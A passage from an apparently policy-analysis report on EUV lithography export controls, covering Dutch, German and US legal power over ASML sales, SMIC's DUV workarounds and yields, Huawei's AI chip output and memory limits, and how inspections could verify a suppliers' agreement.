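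On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government announced that it would require licences for both models. From the next day, ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The Dutch trade minister said she had acted "for our safety". The change gave her government the final decision on each sale, but only because it had adopted a control that Washington wanted. The Dutch requirement was broader than the American one, since it applied to exports anywhere outside the EU.

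The United States made a similar offer in December 2024. Its new rules added measuring equipment and software to the restricted technologies and named more fabs, most of them in China, according to ASML (2024). The rules also extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking tools, but exempted those exported from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. The Dutch government then announced that exports of some measuring and inspection tools would require a licence from April 2025.

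Because of that exemption, American politicians who want to stop a Dutch sale still have to lobby against it. In April 2026 Representative John Moolenaar wrote to the secretary of state that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China that autumn, and urged the administration to curb such sales (Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026)).

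### Dutch and German licences

Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, a company needs permission from the member state where it is based to export anything on a common EU list. The Dutch government therefore decides on ASML's applications, and no other EU government has a vote.

Much of the list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on which civilian goods with military uses need export licences. The Wassenaar list includes every scanner that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, so it covers EUV. Scanners with longer wavelengths are on the list only if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less. The list calculates this with the Rayleigh criterion, fixing k1 at 0.35. For the best immersion scanners, that gives

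0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

Immersion scanners therefore stayed off the list, even though chipmakers can use them to print at 38 nanometres.

Wassenaar's members, which include Russia, decide by consensus, so any of them can stop the others from adding immersion scanners to the control list or removing EUV from it. According to Hetzner, an American government commission on AI concluded in 2021 that Wassenaar was too slow and its decisions were not binding, and recommended working directly with the Dutch and Japanese. Listing a machine commits governments only to require a licence, which they can grant, as the Dutch did in 2018.

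EU law allows a country to add its own export controls for public security, and the Dutch used this power for their DUV rules. Since the EU added immersion machines to its common control list in November 2025, the Netherlands can no longer drop the licence requirement for them by itself, though it can still approve sales.

The Dutch government also controls some sales to friendly countries. A general EU authorisation covers most listed goods going to the United States and Japan. It does not cover Taiwan or South Korea, so ASML needs Dutch licences to supply TSMC's and Samsung's home fabs.

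Germany has less power to block a sale than its importance to EUV suggests. Zeiss or Trumpf would need a German licence to send specially designed EUV parts straight to China. But only the most sensitive items, such as some nuclear and missile technology, need a licence to move between EU member states. EU rules also let a country control other listed goods that are passing through a second member state on their way out of the EU, but not if a company there is going to process them first. Building mirrors into a scanner almost certainly counts as processing, so once Zeiss's optics are in Veldhoven, the Dutch government decides whether they can be exported.

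The German government could also use a stronger power under its foreign trade act, which lets ministers stop an individual transaction to protect essential security interests. Such an order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation. Using this power against ASML would probably lead to a dispute over the EU's single market. It would also be slow to take effect if ASML had optics in stock.

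### What American law covers

Four parts of US export law could apply to an EUV scanner built in the Netherlands.

| Rule | When it applies | Position of a Dutch EUV scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Content threshold | Controlled American parts exceed 25% of the price | Below the threshold in the audit of the first Chinese order |
| Foreign direct product rule | The machine, or a chip inside it, was made with certain American technology, software or equipment | Exempt from the chip-equipment version since December 2024 |
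| Limits on US persons | An American citizen, resident or company supports an advanced Chinese fab | Individual Americans working for Dutch companies exempt since October 2023 |
| Ordinary export control | A part leaves the United States | Applies to every light source from San Diego |

When officials apply the content threshold, they count only parts that would need a licence for the destination. A scanner could contain many ordinary American screws and cables without their counting towards the 25%.

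The foreign direct product rule applies according to how a machine, or a component such as a control chip, was made, regardless of how much American content the machine has. Nearly any modern machine could therefore qualify. The rule also specifies which destinations or buyers it covers, and Washington can exempt whole countries. Casteels calls it a tool that The Hague can't match, which is true of its potential scope, but for now the exemption keeps it from covering Dutch scanners. The MATCH Act would let the Netherlands keep control only if it matched the American restrictions.

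The limits on US persons apply to people and companies, whatever product is involved. When they came into force in October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later Washington exempted individuals working for companies based in allied countries, but it did not exempt American companies. ASML's San Diego division is an American company, so it would still need permission to support an advanced Chinese fab.

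Ordinary export control is the simplest of the four and probably the strongest. The Commerce Department can require a licence for light sources even when they are bound only for Veldhoven, and attach conditions on where the finished scanner may go. The department can also act quickly. In August 2022 it stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China with a letter that took effect at once.

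### Does Washington own the technology?

A common explanation for American influence is that the US government owns the technology behind EUV and licenses it to ASML. Several commenters make this claim in the forum thread *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools* (2025).

The history behind the claim is real, but the legal terms gave Washington much less than a veto. American national laboratories developed EUV in the late 1980s as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme. In 1997 the consortium led by Intel agreed to put $250 million into further work at three of those laboratories.

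Schacht and McLoughlin (1998) set out those terms for Congress in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*. The laboratories and their partners could negotiate who would own an invention. The government always kept a licence to use it for its own needs. It also had "march-in" rights, which let it make the owner license the invention to others in exceptional circumstances. Such rights help spread a technology but can't stop anyone from exporting it. The agreements had to warn participants that existing export controls applied to the results, but those controls would have applied anyway.

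The inventions are also old. The consortium lasted six years, Hacker writes, so patents filed during its work should have expired by about 2023.

According to the same congressional paper, the consortium was still negotiating a licence in January 1998 with Nikon, which had half of the world market. Critics objected that taxpayers' money would help a foreign firm finish off the American lithography industry. This complicates the usual story of how the Japanese were shut out, because the chipmakers may have been more willing to work with Nikon than the politicians were.

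ASML signed its contract with the consortium in June 1999 (Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999)) and later described itself as a supplier to the consortium and a licensee (ASML (2002)). Accounts differ on what it promised in return. Hacker says ASML had to set up an American research centre and buy from American suppliers 55% of the components for systems sold in the United States, and that nobody enforced this. In a 1999 EE Times article quoted in the forum thread, Ernest Moniz, then undersecretary of energy, said ASML would build an American factory to supply all its US sales if EUV proved viable.

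ASML has a large research and manufacturing site in Wilton, Connecticut, but it assembles its EUV scanners in Veldhoven, so Hacker is probably right about enforcement. In any case, both versions concern American jobs and machines for American buyers, and neither gives Washington any authority over sales to China.

The US government had more control over ASML's acquisitions. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, an American lithography company. The US committee that reviews foreign investments (CFIUS) objected to one small part of the deal, a subsidiary called Tinsley Laboratories that polished optics and brought in about 2% of Silicon Valley Group's revenue. ASML had to try in good faith to sell Tinsley or else run it under restrictions (ASML, *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval*, 2001). That December it sold Tinsley to a Massachusetts company that made optics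 for use in space (ASML, 2001).

The same committee approved the purchase of Cymer on 3 January 2013, according to MLex's *SEC Filing*. It didn't need to block the deal to protect American control of the light source, because Cymer's engineers and factory stayed in San Diego, where US export law applies to everything they ship.

### If The Hague wanted to sell and Washington did not

If the Dutch government licensed the sale of a €240 million EUV scanner to SMIC, the sale might also be legal under current American rules. ASML would need an American licence only if the scanner contained more than €60 million of controlled American parts, and the current value of those parts isn't public.

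The US Commerce Department could change this before the scanner left by ending the Dutch exemption or by cutting the US-content threshold for EUV to zero, as it did for two DUV models in 2023. Export rules don't have to go through the usual period of public comment, and most of those the department issued in December 2024 took effect the same day. Shipping the scanner would take longer because it fills 40 containers.

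American officials would have to deter ASML from making the sale, because they couldn't seize a machine in Veldhoven or give orders to Dutch customs. The civil penalty for breaking US export law can be twice the value of the sale, or €480 million in this case. ASML's need for American parts would be a far stronger deterrent. The company hopes to build about 85 standard EUV scanners in 2027, worth roughly €20 billion, and each needs a light source from San Diego.

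Cutting off all those light sources would also deprive Intel, Micron and TSMC of scanners, so the threat is hard to believe. A ban on using American parts in scanners for China is much more plausible and would be enough to stop the sale.

European law offers ASML limited protection. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws that apply outside the country that made them, and lets the companies recover damages. But it covers only the laws named in its annex, which deal with Cuba and Iran. The European Commission could add the American chip controls, as it added American sanctions on Iran in 2018, a process that took two months. Many large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. ASML would face the same choice, and even if it defied the controls, no European court could make the San Diego factory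 ship a light source.

Under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, the EU could respond with tariffs, limits on public contracts or its own export restrictions if a qualified majority of member states found that Washington was using trade measures to force a decision on the Netherlands. The Commission normally has four months to investigate, and the member states then have about two more to decide, so the EU could penalise Washington for blocking the sale but not in time to save it.

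### If Washington wanted to sell and The Hague did not

If an American president agreed in a trade deal to let China buy EUV machines, the Dutch government could still block new sales by not granting the licences ASML needs to export them there. It could also revoke licences it had already granted, and it wouldn't need a new law to do either.

The United States has no legal means of overriding a Dutch decision to block a sale, and it couldn't supply the machines itself. It could threaten tariffs or withhold light sources until the Dutch gave in, but withholding light sources would harm its own chipmakers.

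The Dutch government has less control over scanners already in the United States. If Intel sold a used one to a Chinese fab, American law would govern the export. EU law has no general equivalent of the American rules that apply when goods move from one foreign country to another, so the Dutch government would have to rely on any conditions attached to the original sale. ASML says customers can't move an EUV machine without its help, which gives the government another way to intervene. But the government requires licences for parts and not for engineers' services, so it would probably need a new rule to stop ASML's staff from helping.

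## How far lacking EUV limits the supply of AI chips

The power to block EUV sales matters for AI only to the extent that AI chips depend on EUV. SMIC already makes Huawei's Ascend 950 processors without EUV, though production is slow and many of the chips are defective. Huawei will probably produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the lack of EUV is only one of the reasons.

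### How SMIC prints fine lines with DUV

In a single exposure, an immersion scanner can't print lines with a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of less than about 76 nanometres. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made with N+3, SMIC's most advanced process, and measured some lines at less than half that pitch.

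| Part of the chip | Pitch | What DUV needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | About 32 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Next three wiring layers | 38 to 44 nm | Double patterning |
| Higher wiring layers | 80 nm or more | One exposure |

On paper, a standard EUV scanner could print all of these in single exposures, since its limit is a pitch of about 26 nanometres.

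In the simplest form of multi-patterning, each of a layer's exposures can land slightly off target. If each is wrong by 2 nanometres and the errors are independent, the gap between lines from two different exposures varies by

√2 × 2 ≈ 2.8 nanometres

In the lowest wiring layer of N+3, the gaps are only about 10 nanometres wide. An error of that size could bring two wires close enough to short-circuit.

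Self-aligned patterning avoids much of this error. The fab prints a ridge, coats its sides with a thin film and removes the ridge, which leaves two walls in its place. Repeating the process gives four. The thickness of the film sets the spacing, so it doesn't depend on aligning separate exposures. But the result is a grid of long parallel lines, and the fab needs further exposures, which still have to be aligned accurately, to cut them into a circuit. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC uses self-aligned patterning for its finest layers.

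### What the extra steps cost

Suppose a layer needs four DUV exposures where EUV needs one, and 40% of the chips work instead of 80%. For a wafer with 100 chips, each exposure of that layer then yields

EUV: 100 × 0.80 ÷ 1 = 80 good chips

DUV: 100 × 0.40 ÷ 4 = 10 good chips

DUV gives about one-eighth as many chips as EUV, based on rough estimates of the number of exposures and the yields. Four exposures is the top of Hacker's range for the 7-nanometre node, and the yields come from unnamed industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times.

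The loss over a whole chip is smaller, because most layers need only one exposure with either method. Take an imaginary chip with 70 layers, ten of which need four DUV exposures each. Without EUV it needs 100 exposures instead of 70. Good chips per exposure fall to

(0.40 ÷ 100) ÷ (0.80 ÷ 70) = 0.35

or about a third of the EUV figure. In this example the lower yield does more damage than the extra exposures.

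JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascend processors, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*).

### Why yield estimates differ

Published estimates of SMIC's yield on AI chips and its 7-nanometre processes range from 20% to 40%. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a September 2026 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of 26% for SMIC's 7-nanometre chips and 90% for TSMC's. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that about 20% of the AI chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, a rival of Huawei, meet specification.

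Much of this spread could come from the size of the chips. A larger piece of silicon (a "die") is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, then

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, shows how yield falls as dies get larger, using the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, yield would be 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, 18% for one of 665 and 12% for one of 800. The published yield range of 20% to 40% would fit dies of roughly 350 to 620 square millimetres.

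Huawei seems to have designed around this problem by using smaller dies. Its previous AI chip, the Ascend 910C, joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* predicted in March 2026 that low yields would make N+3 unsuitable for large data-centre chips, but Huawei is using it for the 950.

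Reliance on DUV can't explain all of SMIC's yield losses. TSMC also used DUV multi-patterning for the original version of its 7-nanometre process, adding EUV only in a later version, and it now reportedly gets yields of 90% from that generation. SMIC's N+3 process has finer wiring than TSMC's, which makes it harder to manufacture, but SMIC also lacks experience and measuring tools that an EUV scanner would not provide.

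### Has shrinking stalled?

David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. Ahmad and Wagner think further shrinking is possible, but at a rising cost. They put SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly denser than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. They estimate that by using quadruple patterning on more layers, SMIC could reach 138 million in a successor, about as dense as TSMC's first 5-nanometre process. Another generation might reach 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip.

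SMIC could attempt these designs, but nobody has reported it making either in volume. Even if it succeeds, it will probably not catch up with TSMC. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, already fits 224 million transistors into each square millimetre. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

Huawei's other plan is to stack two layers of logic, which would fit more transistors in the same area without finer printing. It doesn't expect to use this in an Ascend chip until 2030. A stack needs two working dies and is harder to cool than a single die.

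### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Analysts compare different AI chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 processors that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's central estimates for 2026 are:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
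| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Epoch AI thinks Huawei's total could be as high as 6% of Nvidia's. Other estimates are lower. In 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States that year.

SMIC's capacity is less certain. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that Nikkei's sources put the whole country's monthly output of such wafers at under 20,000 in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within two years. Some of the difference may be because the forecast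 is for capacity and Nikkei's figure is for actual output. Hua Hong is adding a little more capacity, perhaps several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 (heise online, *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*).

Even the lower figure is more than Huawei's newest chips need. Epoch AI expects about 1.07 million Ascend 950s this year, each with two dies. A wafer holds about 143 dies of that size. At a 40% yield, that gives 57 good dies, enough for 28 chips, so Huawei needs

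1,070,000 ÷ 28 ÷ 12 ≈ 3,200 wafers a month

At a 26% yield, the Ascend 950 needs about 4,800 wafers a month. If China produces only 15,000 advanced wafers a month, the chip takes between a fifth and a third of them. Phone chips and other companies' AI processors compete for the rest, but Huawei could probably get more wafers if it had a use for them.

### Memory is the tighter limit

Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese firms obtained about 13 million stacks from abroad, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Half of this year's Ascend chips already use a slower kind of memory, which suits fewer tasks.

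China's leading memory maker, CXMT, can process well over 200,000 wafers a month, but it has only begun converting lines to high-bandwidth memory. The conversion requires equipment for drilling connections through the dies and stacking them. EUV would help CXMT make denser memory, but CXMT would still need this equipment. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked the United States in 2025 trade talks to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory and did not ask for lithography tools.

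They estimated that with enough memory Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 without any EUV. Each counts as about three-quarters of an H100, so the total would be 3.8 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output. The estimate depends on their higher figure for SMIC's capacity. If SMIC's output matched Nikkei's figure, Huawei would run out of wafers before memory, and EUV would matter more.

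### What separates the chips themselves

Nvidia's B300 performs 6.75 times as many low-precision operations a second as the Ascend 950. Nvidia's chip has about 1,700 square millimetres of processor silicon and Huawei's about 800, a factor of 2.1. TSMC makes the B300 on a version of its 5-nanometre process, which packs about 1.2 times as many transistors into each square millimetre as N+3. That leaves

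6.75 ÷ (2.1 × 1.2) ≈ 2.7

for everything else, such as the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed and power supply. Some of this also comes from manufacturing, because better transistors use less electricity and can run faster. Software widens the gap in practice. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, and they still couldn't complete a training run.

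A comparison of data centres gives a similar result. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest by that measure, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and can supply them with 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 can supply about 946 megawatts (Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). Colossus 2 therefore has 14 times the computing capacity with 5.6 times the power, or about 2.5 times as much computing capacity per watt.

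Most of the 14-fold gap therefore comes from the size of the sites. Horinger mainly uses Ascend 910Cs, about 105,000 of them according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. TSMC made many of the dies in those chips, so Horinger is also a poor test of what SMIC can do without EUV.

### What EUV denial does not reach

Most of the computing power available to Chinese AI developers doesn't come from Chinese fabs. ServerNews reports an Institute for Progress estimate that they have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it on American-designed chips. TSMC makes the newer American-designed chips with EUV, so keeping EUV scanners out of China doesn't stop Chinese companies from using chips made with them in Taiwan.

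Some of those chips arrive legally. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that an American rule would allow sales to China of about 890,000 Nvidia H200s and similar chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those sales would provide roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei makes this year. A looser policy could undo much of what the equipment controls achieve. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculated that approving one newer Nvidia chip, the B30A, could shrink America's advantage in computing power acquired in 2026 from 31 times to less than four times.

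But Chinese buyers can't count on such sales, because Beijing discourages them and Washington can withdraw its permission. Nvidia's H200 shipments to the region have so far brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*).

Smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The central estimate of 660,000 was about a third of China's computing power. To get ten times as much high-bandwidth memory through smuggling as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, Huawei would have to spend more than $40 billion, and its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's.

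Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress expects this rented capacity to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Renting avoids moving hardware, but the chips remain under a foreign government's control, and the United States could order American cloud companies to stop serving Chinese customers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that China could connect four or ten times as many weaker chips, because it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China makes both fewer and worse AI chips than the United States. To match Nvidia's 2026 output with this year's mix of Ascend chips, Huawei would need about 39 million of them, 26 times what it will make. Large groups of weaker chips also need more power and more complicated networks. Huawei's 384-chip system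 draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system.

However, a single developer doesn't need to match a whole country. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 processors, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and Horinger already has more computing power than that. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips (Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). Limited supply makes it harder for China to keep up with the largest training runs, but it can't stop Chinese developers from reproducing what others did a few years ago.

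More efficient models also help China compensate for having fewer chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that America's 16-fold advantage in training compute should put its models about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about six and a half months. The Institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, which its owner can try to restrict, and it works better for catching up than for taking the lead. American developers can also use other efficiency gains, and can apply them to far more chips.

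### How long denial takes to work

The Dutch government blocked China's first EUV machine in 2019, but Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC until late 2020. It later obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of American controls, which Patel and colleagues say sustained its production through 2024 and 2025. The EUV ban therefore had little effect on Huawei's supply of AI chips until about 2026.

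A new refusal would also take time to affect the supply of AI chips. Suppose ASML delivered an immersion scanner to SMIC in January 2027 and SMIC took six months to install and test it. With an eight-month production cycle, the first extra Ascends would be ready in March 2028. If fitting them into a data centre took another three months, developers could use them from June 2028. An EUV scanner would take longer, because SMIC has never run one in production. If it needed three years to develop a process, the chips would enter service around the end of 2030.

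Withholding new scanners would therefore do little to limit AI development over the next year or two. Controls on finished chips, memory and cloud services work much sooner. Withholding scanners has more effect on how much computing power China can build for itself in the 2030s.

### How much of the gap is due to EUV

Nvidia's 26-fold advantage over Huawei in 2026 is the product of a factor of 3.9 from making more chips and a factor of 6.6 from differences between the chips. Memory explains most of the first factor, and EUV contributes mainly to the second. Denser printing accounts for a factor of 1.2 in the comparison with Nvidia's B300 and about 2 in the comparison with Rubin. Attributing the full effect of Nvidia's larger dies to EUV as well raises the range to between 2.5 and 4. This overstates EUV's contribution, since better yields on DUV machines would let Huawei use larger dies too.

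If SMIC had been using EUV for years and nothing else were different, Huawei might have produced 1.2 to 4 times as much computing power in 2026, or roughly 5% to 15% of Nvidia's output instead of just under 4%. With plentiful memory but no EUV, Huawei's output might have reached 17% of Nvidia's. These calculations are rough and leave out any gains from more efficient transistors, but they suggest that EUV explains less than half of the present gap.

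The lack of EUV will probably limit Huawei's supply of AI chips more once the company has enough memory, because it will then need more and better processor dies from SMIC. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, counting only Chinese-made memory for Huawei. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from 2.7 times to 9 times.

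## What a suppliers' group would gain

The Netherlands, the United States and, with more difficulty, Germany can each block the supply of EUV scanners, but none can guarantee it to a buyer unless the other two cooperate. A suppliers' group would therefore add little to their power to refuse, but it could let them credibly promise machines, parts and repairs to a country that accepted inspections or limits on the AI it built.

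### Three members to refuse, more to inspect

Three members would be very few for an export-control group, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48. Japan would be the obvious fourth, because its firms make nearly all the blank plates for EUV masks and much of the photoresist. Because resist usually keeps for only months while scanners last for decades, Japan could put pressure on a country that already owned scanners sooner than the Netherlands could.

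In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of EUV photoresist to South Korea. Korean chip production did not stop. Samsung reportedly bought resist from Belgium, and Korean firms started developing their own. Japan lifted the restriction in 2023. A control on resist would work better if every country with a resist plant joined, but even then it would encourage buyers to make their own.

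A group of three or four suppliers could decide who got new EUV scanners, but an inspection group would need different members, because the suppliers would have no right to enter the fabs that hold most of the existing scanners. TSMC had 130 in mid-2024, 56% of the world's total, and probably has about 200 now, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be nearly two-thirds of the 314 that ASML counts in operation. Most of the world's EUV scanners are in Taiwan, and South Korea has many of the rest.

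Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, though this need not rule out inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States. It would be harder to persuade Taipei to admit inspectors from a body in which China had a vote.

### What access would be worth

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model how a dominant country uses the threat of cutting others off. The target gives in only if complying costs it less than losing access would:

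largest demand it will accept = value with access − value without access

China's position without access improves as its engineers get closer to building their own scanner. If a Chinese fab received an EUV machine in January 2027, the resulting AI chips might enter service around the end of 2030. Most forecasts put China's own volume production between 2036 and 2044. The offer would therefore give China EUV roughly six to 14 years earlier, and each year of negotiation reduces that gain by a year.

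Even one EUV scanner would be a large first concession. By the calculation below, a scanner can expose about 29,600 wafers a year for an advanced chip. Huawei needs about 38,000 wafers for this year's production of the Ascend 950, China's main AI chip, if 40% of the dies work. A single machine could print the finest layers on about three-quarters of them. It would be safer to start by servicing the DUV machines China already owns, so that both sides could test the arrangement before anyone delivered an EUV scanner.

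Charging more for scanners would not give the group much control. As Akimitsu notes, a price rise for an input this far up the supply chain barely changes the cost of the final product, so the threat is losing the input altogether. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that it takes three and a half EUV scanners, costing $1.2 billion, to make a year's supply of chips for a one-gigawatt data centre costing $50 billion. Even if the chipmaker recovered the scanners' full cost from one year's chips, doubling that cost would add only 2.4% to the cost of the data centre.

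### How many chips one scanner can print

Supporters of an agreement like scanners because they are few and hard to hide. But each one can print an enormous number of chips. Patel says a scanner exposes about 75 wafers an hour in practice, runs 90% of the time and makes 20 EUV exposures on each 3-nanometre wafer. In a year, that gives

75 × 8,760 × 0.90 ≈ 591,000 exposures

591,000 ÷ 20 ≈ 29,600 wafers

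About 60 dies that nearly fill the scanner's field fit on a wafer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives typical yields of 50% to 85% for advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end. At 60%, each wafer has 36 good dies:

29,600 × 36 ≈ 1.1 million large dies a year

The same scanner could print phone chips. About 640 dies of 100 square millimetres fit on a wafer, and an 85% yield would leave 544 good ones.

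| | At Patel's working speed | At ASML's rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed per hour | 75 | 220 |
| Finished wafers a year | 29,600 | 86,700 |
| Large AI dies a year | 1.1 million | 3.1 million |
| Or phone chips a year | 16 million | 47 million |

Van Gerven reports in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* that the rated speed assumes a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. Older machines are slower and some layers need more light, which probably explains much of the difference between the columns. Nvidia's latest processors use two large dies each, so one scanner could supply about 500,000 to 1.6 million of them a year, given enough memory.

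The number of large dies a scanner can print in a year also depends on the manufacturing process. Samsung's 3-nanometre process has 20 EUV layers, and its 2-nanometre process reportedly has somewhere in the high 20s (TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024)). With 28 layers, the scanner in the left-hand column would print about 760,000 large dies a year instead of 1.1 million. Improvements in the fab increase output. Tom's Hardware reports that the number of EUV scanners at TSMC grew more than tenfold in six years, while the number of wafers processed on them grew more than thirtyfold. Output per scanner therefore rose about threefold, which a limit on the number of scanners would not have prevented.

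### Why a scanner count says little about AI

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025. Its *Methodology* puts the share at about 10% of a larger total, but both figures come to roughly 400,000 wafers. Apple probably used more wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre processes than all four combined.

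At the scanner speed Patel uses, about 14 scanners could have exposed those 400,000 wafers, even if every wafer needed 20 EUV layers. Memory needs EUV too. In Patel's example, a gigawatt of data centre capacity requires 2 million exposures, of which 1.1 million are for 3-nanometre processor wafers and most of the rest are for memory. At that ratio, perhaps 25 scanners could have handled all the EUV work for the four companies' AI chips.

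The world had more than ten times as many scanners. Governments could have banned most of them without forcing chipmakers to make fewer AI chips, provided chipmakers gave up making phone and computer chips first. If chipmakers had used every advanced wafer for AI and found enough memory and packaging, they could have made about eight times as many AI processors.

Patel thinks there is little left to shift, because AI has already taken most of the capacity that phone and computer makers could spare. This seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's figures, although AI's share has probably grown since 2025. He may be right about how much companies would shift for profit, but a government racing to build AI could order its chipmakers to shift much more.

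### What inspectors would have to see

A small diversion would be very hard to detect from a fab's total output. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 processors. At Patel's working speed, one scanner could expose the wafers for 25,000 large dies in less than nine days. In a fab with 30 scanners, that is 0.08% of the scanner time available in a year.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require even more precision. It would forbid anyone to keep chips outside monitored sites if their combined computing power exceeded that of 16 Nvidia H100s. By the figures above, fewer than half the good dies from a single wafer would exceed that limit.

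Inspectors would need to know which designs a fab was printing. Each design needs its own masks, about 70 for a 3-nanometre chip. The number of dies on a mask can help distinguish large processors from phone chips, since a mask for a very large processor carries one die, while a mask for phone chips might carry eight. Inspectors could keep a list of approved masks and compare it with the scanners' records of the masks loaded. A determined government could still disguise an AI processor by dividing it into small dies, so inspectors would sometimes have to examine the design itself, which chipmakers guard closely.

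Rejected dies would be another weak point. If a fab told inspectors that 50% of its large dies worked when the true figure was 60%, it could secretly keep six good dies from every wafer, or about 177,000 a year from one scanner's output. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the testing and see the rejects destroyed.

AI chips could be counted much more accurately at packaging plants than by tracking lithography scanners. Epoch AI estimates that the four AI designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. But packaging is a weaker chokepoint than lithography, because new capacity is easier to build. TSMC increased its advanced packaging capacity by about 70% in 2025. The parties to an agreement could use the supply of scanners as leverage and do most of the counting at packaging and memory plants.

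This equipment would need only to reveal tampering, not prevent it, which is the IAEA standard that Ansari argues for. A sealed recorder on each scanner could meet that standard if inspectors checked the seals often enough and a broken seal had consequences.

### Whom the lever binds

In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) gives three tests for a true chokepoint. One country or a coalition of close allies must dominate the market, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and a cut-off must hurt the target much more than the country imposing it. He uses medical masks to show how a dominant supplier can fail the second test. China supplied about three-quarters of American mask imports at the start of 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year.

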